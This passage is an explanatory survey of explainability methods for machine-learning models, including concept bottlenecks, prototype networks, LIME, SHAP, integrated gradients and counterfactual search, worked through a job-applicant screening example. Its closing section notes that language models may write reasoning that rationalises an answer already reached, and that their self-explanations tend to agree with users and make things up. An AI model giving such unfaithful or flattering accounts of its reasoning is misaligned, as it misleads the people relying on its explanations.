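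Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting a concept can create a combination of values that did not occur in the final model's training, because the side channel stays the same when the concept changes. This can also happen without a side channel if someone corrects one concept but leaves a related one wrong, as the doctor in the knee example did. The effect on the score was predictable in that example because the final model only added two weighted values, so more narrowing always raised the score. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for that step, which does not guarantee that more narrowing will raise the score.

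The harmful increases were small and averaged over many photographs, so they do not mean that most individual corrections make a prediction worse. But a hospital would need to test a model both with the few corrections its doctors are likely to make and with all the corrections.

### Getting concept labels from language models

Concept bottlenecks originally needed people to label every concept in every training example. The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays, so ten concepts require more than 360,000 labels from qualified people. Marking words in text has the same problem. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used Lei and colleagues' generator to produce rationales automatically because collecting them from people at scale was too expensive.

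Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for manual concept labels. Their method could turn an existing network into a bottleneck within a few hours, even for ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a modified version that works as follows:

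1. The developers ask a language model, GPT-3, to list concepts associated with each of the 200 activities that the system has to recognise.
2. They remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters or nearly identical to others.
3. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, helps to score how well each concept fits each image.
4. A final layer learns to predict the activity from these scores, using only a few concepts for each one.

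Writing the concepts is cheap. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) used GPT-3 to produce 500 sentences per class, which took about five minutes and cost about $0.20 for each class. At that price, a thousand classes would cost about $200.

But nobody checks whether each concept is present in each image. A high score for "holding a spoon" might partly reflect a kitchen in the background, so a user who corrected the score would also change the kitchen's effect on the prediction. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that language models can also hallucinate labels, and proposes measuring each label's uncertainty and accounting for it during training.

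Espinosa Zarlenga notes that bottlenecks with automatic concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that the concept lists leave out useful information. The method also works only if people can put the concepts into words and a model can recognise them. Both conditions may fail in specialised fields, where expert labels are most expensive.

Concept bottlenecks are now also used for text. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier system needed several GPT-4 queries for every text, so its developers could use only 250 texts from each dataset. The paper's own models handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts without these queries and can also generate text. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of 617 papers on explainability at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 were about concept-based explanations, including methods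 that look for concepts in a network after training.

### Comparing parts of an image with learned examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction by showing examples, so they need no names for the parts of an image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which identified 200 species of birds. Its developers only had to label each photograph with a species. The system makes a prediction in these steps:

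1. A neural network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The system compares every cell with each of its 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents part of a training photograph, such as a bird's head.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity score of the closest cell.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

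If d² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, the similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. The system added these to the evidence for the species and identified it correctly.

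Training begins by minimising

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is low when each photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low when the photograph's cells are far from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of the same species, so that users can see what the prototype represents. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the system relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

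The explanation shows which parts the system compared, but people may not see the resemblance. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a bird photograph for which a related system gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite different to a person. The system compares lists of numbers, and two image parts can have similar lists for reasons that nobody can see. Even when the parts look alike, people can't tell from the explanation whether colour, shape or texture mattered.

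A prototype can also show something irrelevant. In a dataset of skin photographs, only the benign cases had coloured patches beside the lesion, and a prototype network learned a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. This is the same kind of error as the asthma rule in the pneumonia study, but here a person can see it by looking at the prototype. Some later systems let users remove misleading prototypes and retrain the network, though accuracy can fall if users reject features that help.

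Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods. Training can be slow and unstable, and different runs may produce different prototypes. Most of the research concerns images, the subject of 42 of the 53 papers. Researchers also have no agreed way to judge the explanations, and they rarely test them with experts doing real work because such tests are expensive.

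### Joining a network to logical rules

When people already know how a decision should follow from the facts, developers can write that step as a rule and train a network only to find the facts. Suppose an employer applies the rule from the screening table, "pass if experience and skills test", to CVs. For one applicant, the network estimates a probability of 0.9 for experience and 0.8 for the skills test. If the two conditions are independent, the applicant's probability of passing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

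The system can learn from past decisions even if nobody has labelled the facts. A common training loss is −log of the probability given to the correct answer. For this applicant, the loss is 0.33 if the correct answer is a pass and 1.27 if not, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. After training, a recruiter who finds that the applicant never passed the test can change 0.8 to 0. The rule guarantees that the probability of a pass then becomes 0, whereas a final model learned from data might give a different result.

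But a correct decision does not guarantee that the reported facts are correct. A network could achieve a loss of zero by reporting both experience and the test for everyone who should pass, and neither for everyone else. It would then correctly reject an applicant with experience but no test, but falsely report that they had no experience. Labelling some of the facts would discourage this, but it brings back the work of labelling.

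Developers can also use a rule only during training, as a penalty. Suppose nobody should pass without the skills test. If a network gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of passing and a 0.3 probability of having the test, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, assuming independence. Adding a multiple of this probability to the loss trains the network to break the rule less often. The finished network can still break it, so the rule is no longer a reliable explanation of each decision.

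If nobody knows the rule, the system can learn one. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each branch whether an image contains a certain prototype. A person can follow the path to an answer as a series of if-then conditions. But ProtoTree also gave high similarity scores to parts that may look different to people, so readers can follow the logic without knowing what its conditions mean.

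*Concept Flow Models* arranges named concepts in a similar hierarchy, so that each prediction uses only the concepts along its path. The paper proves that this design needs more random concepts than an ordinary bottleneck to keep the classes separable, by a factor equal to the number of branching points. The hierarchy therefore makes one kind of leakage harder, but it does not show that the network has recognised the concepts correctly.

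### Whether training for explanations raises accuracy

At the end of its programme, DARPA reported evidence that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance, though perhaps not in every case. It had initially assumed a trade-off between explainability and performance. The proposed reason for the improvement is that explanations give the system more to learn from. A network trained to identify bone spurs as well as predict a knee's final grade may develop a more useful internal description of the knee than one trained on the grade alone.

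The experiments by Koh and colleagues are a good test because they include a network that learned to predict the concepts alongside the outcome, without having to use them for it:

| Model | Error in grading X-rays (0–3 scale) | Bird species misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

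Learning the concepts reduced the error on both tasks, which supports DARPA's explanation. Making the prediction depend on them improved the results for X-rays but worsened them for birds. Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to decide the grade, so the network loses little by ignoring the rest of the image. The bird concepts evidently leave out details that help distinguish species.

The improvement may come more from the additional labels than from the explanations themselves. On the X-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. But each X-ray had ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck used 2.75 times as many labels in total. This tradeoff is worthwhile if new patients are hard to find and a radiologist can record the concepts while grading, but not if labels are the main expense.

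Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear and the outcome depends on the image only through the concepts. The excess error is how far a model's error exceeds the lowest one possible. With enough training data, they show that

bottleneck's excess error / ordinary model's excess error ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input features, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of random noise in the outcome and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features, outcome noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the ordinary model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, the limit rises to about half. Concepts therefore help most when they are few, complete and easier to measure reliably than the outcome itself.

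Designs without additional labels show no consistent gain. Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six image networks. Accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points in two of them and fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points in the other four. Lei and colleagues also tested rationales on finding similar questions in an online forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Rationales containing about 12% of the words scored 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of each question. This is weak evidence that selecting words helped, because the rationales could include words from the title, and titles alone scored 60.0.

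Concepts may have a larger benefit when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto one type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the bottleneck relied less on the scenery. The researchers designed this test to be difficult and do not expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

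A developer who cares only about accuracy on familiar data can therefore train a network on concept labels but let it bypass the concepts when it makes a prediction. For birds, this was the most accurate option, with an error rate 3.7 percentage points lower than the joint bottleneck's. But the network then outputs its concepts separately from its prediction, so a user who corrects a concept will not change the prediction.

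## Explaining a model that is already trained

Organisations often have to explain a model they cannot redesign or retrain, for example because they bought it from another company. They need a post-hoc method. Feature attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Counterfactual methods search for a change to the input that would lead to a different decision. The screening table is small enough to check every possible change by hand. The applicant without experience (E), the skills test (T) or a gap-free employment record (G) scored 20 and needed 50 to pass.

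### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one if only small changes to a single case are considered, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program works as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of the case. For a text it deletes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches of similar pixels.
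2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
5. It shows the user the weights in that sum.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

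where f is the original model, z an altered copy, D its distance from the original case, and Ω a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. The kernel width σ determines how quickly a copy loses weight as its distance grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing, but the explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts contained the same pattern, so the problem could not be seen from the classifier's accuracy.

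The screening table has only eight rows, so LIME can use all of them instead of a sample. Suppose almost all the weight is on the applicant's own row and the three rows that differ from it by one feature. The simple model then has to match those four scores, and its weights are the effects of single changes:

- E: 30 − 20 = 10
- T: 30 − 20 = 10
- G: 40 − 20 = 20

If all eight rows have equal weight, LIME arrives at the same weights as the additive model fitted to the table earlier. Each one is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it:

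- E: (30 + 80 + 45 + 90)/4 − (20 + 30 + 40 + 45)/4 = 61.25 − 33.75 = 27.5
- T: also 27.5, because the table treats experience and the test alike
- G: (40 + 45 + 45 + 90)/4 − (20 + 30 + 30 + 80)/4 = 55 − 40 = 15

The employment gap is the most important feature in one explanation and the least important in the other. The narrow version describes single changes exactly but predicts larger ones poorly. For an applicant with experience and no gap, it predicts 20 + 10 + 20 = 50, which would be a pass, but the real score is 45. For an applicant with experience and the skills test, it predicts 40, but the real score is 80.

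### Choosing the neighbourhood

Between these two extremes, the result depends on the kernel width. If D² is the number of changed features, the weights are:

| Kernel width σ | Weight of a row with one change | E and T, each | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 25.3 | 15.6 |

The gap comes first whenever σ is below about 0.89. A company could therefore change the main reason it gives the applicant without changing the model or the applicant's data.

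*Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow neighbourhood for models whose behaviour changes sharply from one case to the next, but adds that choosing a reasonable width is difficult or impossible when the model's shape is unknown. It usually is unknown, since people rarely need LIME for a model they already understand. A wide neighbourhood gives significant weight to more of the random copies, so repeated runs tend to agree better. It also includes changes large enough to reverse a decision. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes a variant called OptiLIME that automatically chooses a width to balance stability against how closely the explanation matches the model.

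A user can also report how well the simple model fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. If the fit is poor even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe the model faithfully there. The pieces of the explanation can also be unsuitable. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia, greying out patches cannot explain that prediction.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

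Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to a model's features under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

The calculation compares the applicant with a reference case. Suppose the reference case has all three favourable features and scores 90. Taking the features away one at a time leads from 90 to the applicant's 20, but the points lost at each step depend on the order:

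| Order of removal | Lost with E | Lost with T | Lost with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, T, G | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| E, G, T | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| T, E, G | 5 | 45 | 20 |
| T, G, E | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| G, E, T | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| G, T, E | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 27.5 | 27.5 | 15 |

In the top row, for example, losing experience reduces the score from 90 to 45, losing the test then reduces it to 40, and the gap reduces it to 20. The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the 70 points that separate the two cases. A program would show them as negative numbers because each missing feature lowered the score.

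The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value for feature i, d is the number of features, and S is a set of other features that already have the applicant's values. The sum covers every possible S. The output v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For experience, this gives

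(1/3)(45 − 90) + (1/6)(40 − 45) + (1/6)(30 − 80) + (1/3)(20 − 30) = −27.5

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of the value function v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The values must account for the whole prediction. A feature that the definition treats as missing must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its value must not fall.

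The Shapley values in this table match LIME with equal weights only because having both experience and the test adds 40 points beyond their separate effects, with or without a gap. If the top score were 98 instead of 90, LIME's three weights would add up to 76, while the Shapley values would add up to the actual difference of 78.

### Choosing the reference case

Lundberg and Lee's proof does not specify which reference case to use, and different choices give very different explanations of the same score. Suppose the reference applicant has experience and no gap but has not passed the test, and so scores 45. Removing experience first lowers the score by 5 points, and adding the gap then lowers it by 20. If the gap is added first, the score falls by 15 points, and removing experience then lowers it by 10. The average reductions are 7.5 points for experience and 17.5 for the gap. The test gets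 zero because neither applicant has passed it.

| Reference case | Score | Applicant's shortfall | E | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 90 | 70 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 15 |
| E and T | 80 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| E and G | 45 | 25 | 7.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Average over all eight rows | 47.5 | 27.5 | 9.375 | 9.375 | 8.75 |

All four rows are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point with a model that multiplies two numbers. When both are 1, each gets half the credit if the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the reference is (1, 0). The user therefore has to decide which comparison matters. An applicant who wants to know why they were rejected should be compared with one who passed. The reference applicant with experience and no gap also failed, so that comparison explains why one rejected applicant scored lower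 than another.

A single reference case is easy to understand when there is an obvious one. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives the example of comparing a business's results with the previous month's. It recommends averaging over many reference cases when any single one would be arbitrary. A single reference case is often arbitrary for tabular data, which rarely has a neutral reference point, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026).

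*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that the averaging in Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model did not use for the case in question, even when all features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose a model scores office applicants only on typing and warehouse applicants only on lifting, each from 0 to 1. Half of past applicants applied for each kind of job, and the average score for each skill is 0.5. An office applicant with 1 for typing and 1 for lifting scores 1, which is 0.5 above average. The Shapley values are 0.375 for typing, zero for the type of job and 0.125 for lifting, which the model did not use for this applicant.

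Lifting had no effect on this applicant's score, yet it gets a quarter of the credit because some of the combinations replace the office job with a warehouse job, where lifting counts. The type of job determines which skill matters, but its positive and negative effects cancel out. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing cases into groups in which the same features matter and explaining each case by its group. Limiting the reference cases to office applicants would also solve the problem here, but with a large model the user may not know which groups exist.

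### Treating features that go together

When reference cases come from real data, a program also needs a rule for filling in missing features that are correlated with known ones. Suppose a model gives a score of 80 to anyone with the skills test and 20 to everyone else, ignoring experience. In the employer's records, half the applicants have both the test and experience and half have neither, so the average score is 50. An applicant with neither scores 30 points below average.

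Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. It attributes all 30 points to the test and none to experience, which matches how the model works. But it has to run the model on people with experience and no test, and the training data contains nobody like that. A complicated model may behave strangely on such cases.

Conditional SHAP fills in missing features only from records that match the known ones. Here, the records that match the applicant's lack of experience all lack the test too, so adding experience first lowers the expected score from 50 to 20. Whichever feature is added first gets all 30 points, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 15, even though the model ignores experience.

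The interventional version is better for finding out what the model used, for example when a borrower contests a decision. The conditional version can help an auditor find out whether a model's scores carry information about sex or race through other features, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model used sex or race directly. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but the most popular programs typically calculate the interventional version (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*). Readers of a report that uses SHAP therefore need to know which version it used.

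### Why SHAP programs approximate

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features. Three features have eight combinations and 20 have 1,048,576. With 100 reference cases, explaining one prediction from 20 features would take about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general method, runs a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance weights with

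(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of features with the applicant's values and C(d, k) is the number of combinations of that size. These weights make the fitted sum equal the Shapley values if the program uses every combination. With 15 features, a combination with k = 1 has a weight of 1/15, about 1,700 times the weight of one with k = 7. The formula is infinite for the reference case and the applicant, which forces the sum to match the model exactly at both.

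The structure of some models makes exact SHAP values faster to calculate. TreeSHAP calculates them for decision trees by working through the branches, in time proportional to trees × leaves × depth². Marzouk and colleagues proved that interventional values are feasible to calculate for many tree models that predict numbers, while conditional values are computationally hard even for a single tree with realistic data. They also found that for neural networks, even values based on comparison with a single reference case are hard to calculate. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that exact calculation is efficient for networks whose internal numbers have only two possible values if both the width and the number of connections are limited, but that limiting depth is not enough.

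When SHAP relies on sampling, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan refusal for which the top factors in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, the current account and credit history. The researchers ran SHAP five times per case on four datasets, drawing 100 reference cases each time. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

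The SHAP values changed little between runs, but several features had similar values, so small errors were enough to reorder them. The order matters because people usually see the reasons as a ranked list. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the variation, but a single run on 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Fixing the random numbers would produce the same list every time, but the list would be just as arbitrary. Summarising the reference data as a few typical cases made the runs more consistent, but often gave a different top three from the full data.

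### Integrated gradients

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which makes it impractical to calculate a Shapley value for each pixel. For a neural network, a program can instead calculate the gradient for every pixel at once, which is faster. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly.

The gradient at the image itself can be misleading. Suppose a network's output rises in step with an input x until both reach 1, then stays at 1 however large x becomes. If x is 2, the gradient is zero, and x appears not to matter. Yet the output would be zero if x were zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference case to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the attribution

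(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x the input and x′ the reference case. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the reference case to the input. In the example, the path goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output.

The method needs inputs that can vary smoothly, which the yes-or-no features of the screening table cannot. But this formula reproduces all eight scores and also accepts fractions:

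20 + 10E + 10T + 20G + 40(E × T) − 5(E × G) − 5(T × G)

On the path from the applicant with all three features to the applicant with none, the features fall from 1 to 0 together. If t is their shared value, the gradient for experience is 10 + 40t − 5t = 10 + 35t, and the gradient for G is 20 − 10t.

| Value of t | Gradient for E | Gradient for T | Gradient for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference case) | 45 | 45 | 10 |
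| 0.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 15 |
| 0 (applicant) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average along the path | 27.5 | 27.5 | 15 |

Each feature falls by 1, so the attributions are −27.5, −27.5 and −15, the same as the Shapley values. The gradients at the applicant equal the weights from LIME's narrow neighbourhood. The attributions' agreement with the Shapley values depends on a formula that assigns made-up scores to people with half an employment gap, so Shapley values are the more natural choice for this kind of data.

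In practice, the program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far off. When they applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions fell mainly on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. The edges of the lesions counted towards the grade and the interiors against it, which suggests that the network had learned to look for boundaries.

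The usual reference for photographs is a completely black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with no signal and a score near zero, and a black image generally meets both conditions. But the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so a black pixel gets zero even if the network recognised a cat by its black fur. An image of random noise avoids this problem but makes the edges in the result less clear.

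Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same reference case. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, the number that ends at 1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values divide the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues said that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that their method, integrated gradients, was the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides corrected sets of conditions that identify the method uniquely.

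### Explaining a score or a decision

All these attributions explain the applicant's score. The methods can also explain the decision if the user replaces the score with 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection:

| Method | Score: E, T, G | Decision: E, T, G |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 10, 10, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 27.5, 27.5, 15 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley, reference with all three | 27.5, 27.5, 15 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
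| Shapley, reference with E and G | 7.5, 0, 17.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The employment gap gets credit in every explanation of the score but in no explanation of the decision, because it never changes who passes. An employer who tells the applicant that the gap was the main reason for the rejection would be making a false statement, even if the calculation behind it is correct.

The two rows of zeros are also correct. No single change would get this applicant through, and the reference applicant with experience and no gap was rejected too, so those settings cannot explain the rejection. But for an employer who ranks applicants, the relevant explanation is of the score.

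### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people directly what would have changed the result. One of their examples is a borrower with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. The Court of Justice later suggested that information of this kind might satisfy the GDPR. To find it, a program looks for altered data x′ that minimise

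λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the real and altered data. The program finds the best x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

For the screening table, let f be 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, let y′ be 1, and let d be the number of changed features:

| Features added | Decision | Value to minimise |
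|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | λ |
| Any one | Rejected | λ + 1 |
| E and G, or T and G | Rejected | λ + 2 |
| E and T | Passed | 2 |
| All three | Passed | 3 |

Once λ is above 2, adding experience and the skills test has the lowest value. This is the smallest change that reverses the decision.

The same search fails if it uses scores and minimises the squared error from the pass mark of 50. Experience without a gap scores 45, for a squared error of 25, while experience with the skills test scores 80, for a squared error of 900. The program would therefore recommend gaining experience and closing the gap, which leads to another rejection. The developer can avoid this by penalising only scores below 50.

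The explanation also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as small.

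They recommend dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If it is £8,000 for income and two years for experience, a raise of £4,000 counts as 0.5 and two more years of work count as 1. Measuring distance this way also favours changing a few features over changing many slightly, which makes the result easier to read. For the law students, only exam scores and, for some students, race changed, while earlier grades stayed the same. The user has to set by hand how much a change in a yes-or-no feature counts, because the MAD of such features is usually zero.

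### Deciding which changes are possible

According to the program's output, two Black students would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's predictions depended on race. Preventing the search from changing race would make the advice more practical but remove the evidence of possible discrimination. People who want to contest a decision therefore need a search that can change any input, while people who want to do better next time need one limited to what they can change. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race, because race may matter in some other combination of changes.

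Even among changeable features, the number of changes can be a poor measure of effort. An applicant could take the skills test in an afternoon, but may need a year to gain experience and cannot undo a past employment gap. If the applicant cannot gain experience, the screening table contains no counterfactual, because applicants without experience fail in every row. The employer should then tell the applicant so instead of recommending the test alone.

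Features can also depend on one another. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering changes in income together with changes of career, so that the altered data describe a realistic person. They warn that the nearest counterfactual to an image may not be realistic. The search for it is essentially the same as the one used to make altered photographs, such as the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon.

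### Many answers, and no quick way to the best one

Most decisions have more than one counterfactual. Suppose an applicant lacks ten qualifications and would pass with any three. There are 120 equally small sets of changes, and the company chooses which to mention. Wachter and colleagues favour giving people several varied counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the easiest for a particular person. They find these counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points. A longer list is more likely to include something useful, but it is harder to read.

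A program can easily find the smallest change for the screening table, by checking the seven alternatives, and for decision trees. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, it can work out the smallest change that reaches each favourable endpoint and pick the smallest of these, which takes at most 1,000 comparisons. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They found that for most other kinds of model, including common neural networks and combinations of many trees, no known method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time as the model grows.

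They also proved that even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find when features are yes-or-no. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee a value of Wachter's formula within any fixed multiple of the minimum, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

These results concern the worst case, and programs that search by trial and error often find useful counterfactuals in practice. Artelt and colleagues recommend aiming for a reasonably good answer instead of the best one. The theory also provides little information about features that vary continuously, such as income. But a company using a large model should be careful about telling people that a change is the smallest that would have worked, because it can easily check that the change reverses the decision but usually cannot check that no smaller change would.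 This is a reason to choose a decision tree when the smallest change matters.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

As in the knee example, a counterfactual describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. This belief would change if the person had another star sign, but the person would be no less trustworthy. Similarly, passing the skills test might raise an applicant's score without making them any better at the job.

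An extreme case is the suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome and only cancels out noise in another feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed one in a model with two features. Suppose an applicant's test result is their skill plus a bonus for how easy that day's test was. A second feature records the bonus, and the model subtracts it to recover the skill, so an applicant with a result of 70 and a bonus of 10 gets an estimated skill of 60.

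A counterfactual search could report that the estimate would have been 65 if the bonus had been 5, since 70 − 5 = 65. This is true of the model if the result stays at 70. But on a harder paper the applicant would have scored 65, and the estimate would still have been 65 − 5 = 60. The search treated the two features as independent, although one affects the other.

Wilming and colleagues found that most of the attribution methods they studied give importance to a feature like the bonus. They count this as a failure because their definition requires an important feature to be statistically related to the outcome. Someone checking the model would disagree, since the model does use the bonus and could not recover the skill without it. The attribution describes the model accurately and is an error only when people read it as a fact about applicants.

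A search could account for such connections if it had a model of what causes what. Wachter and colleagues did without one, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people checking their data for mistakes do not need them. That is reasonable for a credit file, where one entry can be wrong while everything else is right, but less reasonable for medical advice. For one woman, their program calculated that her predicted risk of diabetes would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. It would take a clinical trial to find out whether bringing her insulin to that level would change her chance of developing diabetes.

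## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction in a sentence, which a rejected applicant would find easier to use than a list of Shapley values. Language models can also give reasons for their own answers. These explanations read alike, but some are much less closely connected than others to the calculation behind the prediction.

### Reasoning, justifications and summaries

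A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it processes all the text so far, including its own output. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, therefore becomes part of the input for the answer and can change what the answer is. But the model may also compute an answer while processing the question, then write steps that lead to that answer.

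When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have affected that answer. The model may draw on traces of the computation that produced the answer, or it may write whatever reasons usually accompany such an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, partly because models tend to agree with users and make things up.

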